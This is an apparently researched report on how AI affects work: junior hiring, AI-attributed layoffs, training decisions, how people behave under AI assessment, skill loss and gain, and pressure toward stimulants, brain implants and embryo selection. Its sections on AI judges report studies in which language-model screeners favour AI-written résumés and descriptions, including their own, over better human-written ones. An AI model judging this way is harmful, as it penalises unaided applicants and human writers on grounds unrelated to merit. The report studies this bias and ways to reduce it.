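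In McKinsey's survey, far more respondents reported gains in their own productivity than reported any effect on their organisation's profit. This gap is equally consistent with some padding and with real gains that competition has passed on to customers. If a firm does promote people like Carol over people like Anna, its rivals should eventually benefit, but markets select only weakly among established firms, so the practice could last for years.

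### Fewer openings for beginners

The strongest evidence of change is in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that were in the data throughout. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

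Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them rather than pushing more of them out, so most of the people affected were never hired. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

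The gap does not have to be the work of AI. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of them by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| Differences between occupations allowed for | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
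| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All of these together | −8.0 |

Remote work is a popular alternative to AI as an explanation for youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research arguing that remote work makes young people less worth hiring. But controlling for working from home barely shrinks the gap. Controlling for education roughly halves it, and with all the controls together the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The education result could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

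Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect. They also report that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But the gap has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising, particularly among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

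According to AI World's summary, a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. Junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment continued to grow. The slowdown was greatest for people with mid-tier educations. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, without a discernible fall in total headcount.

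The Canadian evidence mostly points the other way. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that Canadian businesses have been hiring less since chatbots arrived, but in both exposed and unexposed jobs. It also found that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

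The Bank of Canada did find a growing risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations since 2019. As in the American data, the risk grew because unemployed people had more trouble finding work, while workers lost or left their jobs at about the same rate as in other occupations. But that period begins three years before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI can't explain all of the increase. A trade dispute with the United States also made Canadian employers cautious about hiring anyone.

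AI has probably reduced openings for young Americans in some occupations, possibly by much less than 19%. The Canadian results suggest that the availability of AI doesn't automatically reduce openings, and that a weak job market can produce a similar pattern.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Dismissals get more attention than hiring because companies announce them. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news article on the figures, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. These made up 21% of all cuts announced in the 2026 period.

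These cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Their share of all announced cuts has grown partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts in total through November, down 41% from a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92%.

The monthly figures vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to it in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. A few large companies can account for a jump like that, and some announcements cover cuts planned over several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The range of employers citing AI has widened, though. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest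 in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI, as technology companies do.

Employers' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of what caused them. "We are reorganising around AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down", and outsiders can rarely check unless a law requires more disclosure. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast that an employer's plan should name the work AI changes. Checking whether an announcement names that work would also be a useful test of the announcement. Even a genuinely AI-related cut is little evidence of which workers a firm prefers, because a company that closes a whole department dismisses those who are good with AI along with everyone else.

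### Giving up on training too early

Employers and workers may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over. This anticipatory disinvestment can shrink an occupation before AI can do the job.

Suppose a trainee accountant costs a firm £20,000 a year more than her work is worth for two years, and then brings in £10,000 a year more than she costs. If she stays for another eight years, the firm loses £40,000 and then gains £80,000. But if the firm expects AI to take over her work five years after she starts, it would have only three profitable years, worth £30,000, so it doesn't hire her. A student deciding whether to spend years qualifying as an accountant can make the same calculation.

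The expectation that accounting will be automated can help to fulfil itself. Fewer trainees today will mean fewer experienced accountants in ten years, which will make them more expensive and automation more attractive. Individual firms have little reason to prevent this, since each can hope to hire people its competitors have trained. Higher pay will attract new trainees only if they expect it to last.

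The expectation that AI will replace workers can also be wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at reading scans within five years. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists, and the shortage would have been worse if medical schools had followed his advice.

There is more evidence of such expectations than of their effects. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) cites a survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. Neither survey shows that anyone has stopped training. In the United States, the fall in young people's employment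 is concentrated where people already use AI to automate tasks, which suggests that current use matters as well as expectations. The two are hard to separate because firms probably expect the most automation where they already see some.

Anticipation also complicates studies that compare firms with and without AI. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may hold off hiring because it plans to adopt it later. Both groups then hire less, so the comparison understates AI's effect.

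### Whether employers are selecting AI-suited people

Employers who offer fewer openings to beginners seem to be favouring experience rather than selecting people who are suited to AI. If they were selecting for suitability, recent graduates ought to be doing well, since they are generally willing to use new software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but complements what they learn on the job. Experience is not a fixed trait, and almost anyone can acquire it if an employer hires them.

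Selection for skill with AI would require lasting differences in that skill between people. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who did well with AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to do well with it on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80), which looks like a general skill. However, each person's perspective-taking varied from question to question, so at least part of the skill may be a habit that people can pick up. The study didn't train anyone, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn the habit.

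Basic AI use spreads fast. The share of Canadian workers using generative AI at work rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025, according to Statistics Canada. Employers can't have replaced that many people in ten months, so most of the new users must have been existing workers who adapted. Using AI well may take longer to learn. But if a short course can teach most of the skill, an employer has little reason to replace an otherwise good accountant who lacks it. The advantage of people who learned early would then shrink as others caught up.

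Better AI could weaken the pressure further. In Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, AI roughly halved the benefit of being good at answering the questions alone, and reduced the variance in people's ability scores by 59%. It did not have the same effect on collaborative skill, which was worth more on questions the AI tended to get right. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that stronger models will make this skill more valuable, particularly for people whose work includes many different tasks.

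That trend can't continue indefinitely on questions with a single right answer, because if an AI is right 99% of the time, a user can do well by accepting what it says. Both models in the experiment date from 2024, and current ones would probably answer nearly all the questions correctly by themselves. Skill may remain valuable for longer in open-ended work, where someone has to decide what to ask for and whether the result is good.

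How much employers value skill at working with AI also depends on whether AI systems learn to adapt to their users. In the experiment, people adjusted to the AI, but it did not seem to adjust to them. A system that detected what its user had misunderstood or left out could make up for a poor prompt, so employers would have less reason to look for people who write good ones. Riedl and Weidmann raise the opposite possibility, that more responsive systems would increase inequality by helping already able people the most.

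## How people change when AI judges and assists them

Carol runs every email through her firm's AI because her manager counts logins. She would probably stop if her manager stopped counting. But after a few years, she might talk a little like the AI or struggle to write an email about something awkward by herself, and those changes could last even after the counting stopped.

Changes in behaviour that respond to an incentive should end when the incentive does, but changes in habit or skill can last longer. To tell the two kinds of change apart, researchers have to take the AI away and see what people do, but many studies end before then.

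### Presenting oneself to an AI

People describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when an AI assesses them than when a human does. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of this effect, with 13,342 participants in all.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, the AI group rated their own approach 6.00 on average and the other group rated theirs 5.59, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Participants also expected an AI to care more about analytical qualities than a person would. When the researchers asked some people in a later experiment to write down why their expectations of the AI might be wrong, those people presented themselves about as they would to a human assessor.

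To see whether the change lasts, the researchers gave 1,138 people the same questionnaire twice, at least four days apart, and switched the assessor for some of them. People who switched rated themselves 6.00 on average under AI and 5.52 under a human, and the order made no clear difference. The change looks like a response to an incentive, because it reversed as soon as the assessor changed. But each person had been assessed by AI only once or twice, which is hardly enough to form a habit.

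People may form habits in other dealings with AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People who knew that their decisions would train an AI decided differently, and the change persisted. However, training an AI differs from being judged by one.

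Goergen and colleagues also advertised a real event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork. One version of the advertisement said an AI would assess applicants, and the other said a human would. Among the 278 applicants, those told to expect an AI rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for those told to expect a human, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

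Even a modest shift in how people describe themselves can change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who rated themselves above 6 for analytical thinking, 27% of the participants in the two-stage study would have got in under an AI assessor but not under a human one. The employer would partly be selecting people who exaggerate in the direction they think will help them with an AI assessor. Telling applicants that an AI does the first round and a human makes the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

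### Working for an AI judge

It takes applicants more effort to change how they work than how they describe themselves. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. About half knew that ChatGPT would rank the captions, and the rest knew that a graduate student would.

People with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). At the same length, their captions were graded 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower in quality, whether by people or a language model. They were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly by looking for pasted text. Beliefs about how leniently the judge marks can't explain these differences, because everyone competed only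 against people with the same judge. The experiment lasted about 75 minutes and nobody changed judges, so it can't show whether the differences would last.

Grading every caption with AI cost $11.67 and a day of programming. Human grading cost $6,480, more than 500 times as much. An employer might accept slightly worse work to save that much, and competitors would then feel pressure to do the same.

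AI scoring is already common in British call centres. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, typically with software that analyses the sentiment of each call. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can score all of them. Union representatives told the researchers that these scores can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.

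Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores. Representatives worried that the software might penalise accents, tone of voice or neurodivergent speech, though managers and suppliers typically say it analyses only the technical content. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could ask a manager to correct a score.

The survey covered exposure and opinions but did not measure whether anyone now speaks differently. Because workers can't see the scoring rules, they would have to guess what scores well, as the job applicants did, and an agent who flattens her accent may gain nothing by it. She would also be doing it on every call, possibly for years, and habits are more likely to form that way than in a single online session.

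### Using AI to please AI

Another way to satisfy an AI judge is to let an AI do the writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. The same models then chose between the human and AI versions. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first. These are the results for text by GPT-4:

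| What the text described | AI judges chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If quality alone explained the AI judges' preference for GPT-4's descriptions, people should have chosen them about as often. But only 13 people took part, so the human figures are rough. With film summaries by the older GPT-3.5, people and AI judges chose the AI version equally often.

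An applicant may gain little from using the same model as the employer. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data from all 75 combinations of writer, judge and subject. After adjusting for the overall appeal of each model's writing and each judge's overall preference for AI text, he found that models chose their own writing only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the data are probably insufficient to detect a true effect smaller than about 3 points. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) also found that AI judges preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, even when a different, smaller model had written the AI summaries.

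### What an unaided applicant loses

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether language models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such models were common. They had several models rewrite the short summary at the top of each résumé and then choose between the versions. GPT-4o chose its own summary over the human one about 99% of the time, and they estimate it would still do so about 91% of the time if the two were equally well written. Three of the models chose their own summaries even where human readers thought the human version was better.

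The researchers then simulated a shortlist in which ten résumés competed for four interviews. Five had human-written summaries, and the other five were for the same candidates but had summaries written by the model that did the screening. Without bias, each résumé would have a 40% chance of an interview. In the paper's chart, the AI-written share of the shortlist exceeds the human-written share by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the occupation, so AI-written résumés get about 2.5 to 3.2 of the four places. Xu and colleagues describe the AI-assisted candidates as 23% to 60% "more likely" to make the shortlist, but those figures are the gap in shares.

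An applicant who writes unaided would therefore have a 31% chance in the least affected occupation and a 16% chance in the most affected. The table extends this calculation to other levels of AI use, assuming the ratio between the two groups' chances stays the same.

| Share of applicants using AI | Chance for an unaided applicant | Chance for an AI user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| Half | 16–31% | 49–64% |
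| Nine in ten | 11–26% | 42–43% |
| All | – | 40% |

When half of the applicants use AI, the AI users' chances rise well above the original 40%. When nearly everyone uses it, their chances fall almost back to 40%, and the few applicants without it have a lower chance than ever. Applicants then have to use AI just to keep the chance they started with. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax", because people have to pay for a good model to enter the market.

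The disadvantage in real hiring is probably smaller when employers look at more than a summary. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven newer models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine models score the applications. When the judges saw only the letter, the most favoured model added 0.45 points out of ten to a candidate's average score. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points.

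Applicants could still lose interviews because of the model they used. In the worst combination, the strong candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used a better commercial model. About two of every 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the difference in models, in addition to about two who would have lost them anyway when the letters were added. None of the letters were human-written, so the test doesn't measure what an unaided applicant would lose.

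Employers can reduce the bias too. Xu and colleagues told the AI judges to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. For one model, the gap between how often it chose AI summaries and human ones fell from 79 to 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o's gap fell only from 82 to 61. Taking a majority vote among GPT-4o and two small models with little bias reduced the gap to 30.

Even a fair judge would have less information about applicants than before. A good cover letter used to be some evidence of ability, because able people found it easier to write one. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that AI had made written applications so uninformative that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often.

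### Writing for AI readers

Sellers and publishers face the same incentive as applicants when AI systems choose what people see. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, one with a description written by a person and the other with one written by GPT-4. Based on Laurito and colleagues' figures, the GPT-4 description would win 89% of the customers who let an AI choose, but only 36% of those who read the descriptions themselves. Once more than about 26% of customers let an AI choose, a shop would sell more by using the GPT-4 description, even though most human readers like it less.

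Search engines can create a similar incentive. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews studies in which systems that rank passages by meaning ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Other studies found a similar bias toward AI-generated images and videos.

These experiments tested AI systems, so they don't show how many businesses are rewriting their pages. AI-like text could spread even if no business deliberately wrote its pages to suit the ranking system. Pages that happened to suit it would get more visitors, and other publishers would copy what those pages had in common, much as firms in Alchian's account copy profitable rivals.

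### Words and ideas

Some changes happen without any incentive. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and those words are now more common in human writing. Much of the increase comes from people using the models to write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in the medical database PubMed, which implies that authors ran at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts through a language model. Those authors may still speak as they did before.

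Speech is therefore a better test of whether people themselves have changed. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) covers podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. It compares how often people said "delve" with a synthetic control, an estimate of how often they would have said it if ChatGPT had never come out. In the academic talks, use of the word rose above this estimate by more than chance would explain (p = 0.010). Fortune (2025) reports that academic YouTubers used some of the words that chatbots favour up to 51% more. But academics often script their talks, and may have used AI to help write the scripts.

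Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, avoided this problem by using 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words that AI overuses became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance. Fourteen of the 20 words rose and six fell. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but that increase was not statistically significant.

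Podcasters aren't paid to use words like "surpass", so if AI made these words more common, it did so by changing people's habits. But a comparison of two periods can't rule out that the words were becoming more popular anyway, or show whether people would stop using them if they stopped reading AI-written text.

AI may narrow the range of ideas as well as words. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study that found a sharp drop in the diversity of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media after ChatGPT's release. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which evaluators rated individual stories as more creative when the writers received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

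*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that when an AI suggested text as people wrote, they put less effort into searching their own memories for ideas and more into judging and developing its suggestions. This may be one reason AI could make people's writing more alike, because writers who start from the same model's suggestions are likely to produce similar work. The change happened while people were using the AI, and they may go back to their own ideas when they write alone.

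AI's suggestions can help each writer while making their work as a group less varied. This could also happen to firms that ask the same model for business plans. Fewer different plans would then compete, and a good one might take longer to emerge.

### Skills that fade

People who let an AI do part of their job get less practice at that part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether their skill declines as a result. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction.

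The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors have no incentive to miss adenomas, so if the software caused the drop, it probably did so by changing where or how carefully they looked.

Other explanations are possible because the study did not assign AI use at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may vary with the season. The doctors also continued to use AI in other examinations. The study therefore suggests that they performed worse when the AI was off for a given patient, but it can't show whether their skill would recover if the AI were permanently removed.

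If doctors lose skill by relying on AI, a hospital may see no harm until the software fails or a doctor has to notice that it is wrong. Patients can rarely compare how skilled doctors are without AI, so competition gives hospitals little reason to pay for practice without it.

### Skills that last

Training with AI can also improve people's skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection software later performed better colonoscopies independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the result. This result and the Polish finding could both be right, because software that points out growths may show beginners what to look for while leading experts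 to look less carefully.

The design of the tool also matters. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths with or without AI, then took an exam without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students who had no AI, but 17% worse in the exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% but had no measurable effect on exam scores.

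The best evidence of lasting gains at work comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. Agents with the AI resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system broke down, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

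The company did not introduce the AI at random, and an outage shows only what people can do without it for a short time. But these were real employees who had used the system for months, and they seem to have learned from it. Less skilled agents also began to write more like the company's best agents, whose conversations the AI was trained on, and in this case the more uniform language was part of the improvement.

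## Whether competition would push people to augment themselves

The customer support agents got better at their work by practising with AI, without changing their bodies. Other people might go further and take a stimulant, get a brain implant or choose an embryo with a high predicted IQ. Some will want to do these things even without competition. Competition matters when people would rather not augment themselves but expect to lose to those who do.

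### The augmentation game

Suppose Dana and Eli are equally good freelance engineers competing for a contract worth 10 to the winner. Either can augment but loses 3 by doing so, counting money, discomfort and risk to health. If only one augments, that person wins. Otherwise each has an even chance, worth 5 on average.

| | Eli doesn't augment | Eli augments |
|---|---|---|
| Dana doesn't augment | 5 each | Dana 0, Eli 7 |
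| Dana augments | Dana 7, Eli 0 | 2 each |

Whatever Eli does, Dana is better off augmenting. She gets 7 instead of 5 if he doesn't augment, and 2 instead of 0 if he does. Eli is in the same position, so both augment and get 2 each, when they would have got 5 each if neither had augmented. In this contest, ability is a positional good, meaning that its value to Dana depends on having more of it than Eli.

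Suppose augmentation also lets each of them do extra work worth 4 for other clients. If both augment, they get 6 each, compared with 5 without it. Both gain whenever augmentation adds more to a person's output than it costs. If the extra work were worth only 2, they would still augment, even though they would end up with 4 each instead of 5. Widespread augmentation therefore wouldn't show that people benefit from it.

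Real augmentation doesn't guarantee a win. If it raised the chance of beating an unaugmented rival from 50% to 60% in a contest for a prize worth 10, it would add only 1 to a person's expected winnings, and nobody would pay 3 for it. To be worth that price, it would have to raise the chance above 80%. How much pressure people feel to augment themselves therefore depends on how well the available methods work.

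### Stimulant drugs

Some healthy people take methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil to concentrate better. Doctors prescribe these drugs for attention disorders and narcolepsy. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults. Methylphenidate improved performance on cognitive tests by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. If one of two typical people took methylphenidate before a test, they would outscore the other about 56% of the time. In the contest for 10, that would raise their expected winnings by about 0.6.

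The drugs may help less with complicated work. In a 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. The participants had to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. They spent longer and tried more combinations on the drugs than on the placebo, but their solutions were worse on average.

Generic versions of these drugs are cheap and work within hours, so any economic return comes quickly. But they can disturb sleep and raise the heart rate, and methylphenidate and amphetamines can be addictive. The benefits are so small that even mild side effects could outweigh them.

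### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine. The best-known developer is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 the US regulator let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's research by then. The implant lets people with paralysis, including those with the nerve disease ALS, control a computer, but it does not restore movement or natural speech.

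Brain implants can help people who can't use their hands enormously, but so far they offer little to anyone else. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. The company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

Speech implants have also improved. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) reports that people use them at home at speeds approaching natural conversation. In a 2023 Stanford study, a woman with ALS reached 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

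Hale (2026) reports in *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* that Neuralink's implant has no price yet and that trial participants pay nothing. The main risks are those of brain surgery, such as bleeding and infection, and the hardware can fail. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the fine threads that carry the electrodes had slipped out of place. A healthy worker would take these risks to control a cursor slightly less well than with a mouse.

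### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A company can analyse DNA from a few cells of each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence.

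Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gain in a 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. The calculation can be written as:

Gain in IQ = k × 15 × b × √½

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, b is how strongly the score predicts IQ among siblings, and √½ accounts for siblings differing less in their genes than unrelated people do. k is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the mean, on average: 1.54 for ten embryos and 0.56 for two. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. Picking the best of ten would then gain 11.5 points over picking one at random.

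That assumption is equivalent to having a score that explains half of the variation in IQ, and no existing score comes close. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the maximum gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at about 9 points, based on an estimate that common genetic variants explain a third of the variation. The score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* explains 16.4% of the variation in test results among people in UK Biobank, a large British health database.

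Even that figure overstates what parents can use. Part of a score's predictive power can come from some families passing on both certain genes and a better education, which wouldn't help a couple choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same home. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* found that about half of the predictive power of its scores came from differences between families. The newer score kept about 88% of its effect when the researchers compared siblings. This makes b about 0.36, or 0.45 after correcting for the imprecision of the short tests participants took.

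| Embryos to choose from | Gain under Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain with the newer score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1–2.7 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.4–5.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.8–7.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.5–12.0 |

Companies' claims are near the top of this range or above it. Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says the predictor sold by Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, is worth 6 to 9 points. Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, parents who chose the highest would gain only half of it, about 7 points, over choosing at random.

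A child with a 7-point advantage would outscore a typical child about 63% of the time. Many couples would gain less because they don't have ten viable embryos. The predictions are also less reliable for people without European ancestry because most of the research has been on people of Western European descent, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. The first known child from an embryo screened with polygenic scores was born in 2020, so nobody has been able to check a prediction against an adult's career.

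Nucleus charged about $6,000 when it launched the service in 2025, and Herasight charged up to $50,000. IVF itself costs up to $25,000 a cycle, and most women need three to six cycles, according to a company press release published by Fitt Insider. Egg retrieval also carries medical risks, so a fertile couple would take on considerable expense and risk for a few points. Most customers probably need IVF anyway. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless.

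Parents then wait two decades for any effect on earnings, and some of any gain may be taken from other children. *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, an online discussion, gives the example of a child who takes another's place at an elite university. To that extent, parents are playing Dana and Eli's game on their children's behalf.

### Signs of pressure

In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of American adults said they would not want a brain chip that let them process information much faster. But about six in ten thought that people would feel pressure to get one if the chips became common, so many respondents seem to expect that competition would push people to augment themselves.

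*iterated embryo selection* collects older surveys in which between 13% and 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. In 2023 Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and that screening was safe and free. About 38% said they would probably use it to improve a child's chance of getting into a top college, compared with 68% for a test-preparation course. Willingness to use a free service is weak evidence of how many people would pay for it. But approval could rise, as it did sharply for IVF after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

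Some of the pressure on parents comes from companies that sell embryo screening. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that these companies push parents to help their children compete from the start of life. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't buy.

Almost all the evidence on augmentation at work is about drugs. The German health insurer DAK reported in 2015 that 6.7% of employees had used prescription drugs at least once to improve their performance or mood at work, up from 4.7% six years earlier. People with insecure jobs were at higher risk of doing so. Competition for jobs could explain this, but so could stress, and the figures don't show that any employer asked employees to take drugs.

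In the early 2000s, American Air Force pilots on long missions could take dextroamphetamine voluntarily, but under the consent form, commanders could judge pilots unfit for the mission if they declined it. The drug was meant to keep exhausted pilots awake. Stimulants do this much better than they improve rested people's thinking. There is no comparable evidence of employers asking staff to get brain implants.

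### Keeping up with software

AI could make augmentation more attractive. Suppose an AI system also competes with Dana and Eli for the contract, and it beats any unaugmented person but loses to an augmented one. If neither augments, the AI wins the contract and both get 0. If both augment, they get 2 each, as before. Augmentation used to leave them both worse off, but now it leaves them both better off than if neither had augmented.

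Musk makes a version of this argument for Neuralink. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. He thinks people exchange information with computers far too slowly, and that a direct connection would let them keep pace with AI.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister disputed this in a 2024 paper. They estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game. If the limit is in the brain, a faster connection won't help much, and they suggested that Musk could just use a telephone. Their estimate comes from people using ordinary senses and muscles, so an implant might still bypass the limit, though none has yet done so.

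The advantage would also have to last. Once the AI can beat augmented people too, Dana and Eli each lose the 3 they spent and no longer have a reason to augment for this contract. AI developers release better models every few months, but Neuralink took about ten years from its founding to its pivotal trial, and a child from an embryo chosen in 2026 would finish university around 2049. Drugs are available immediately, but their small, one-off gain would not keep pace with improving AI.

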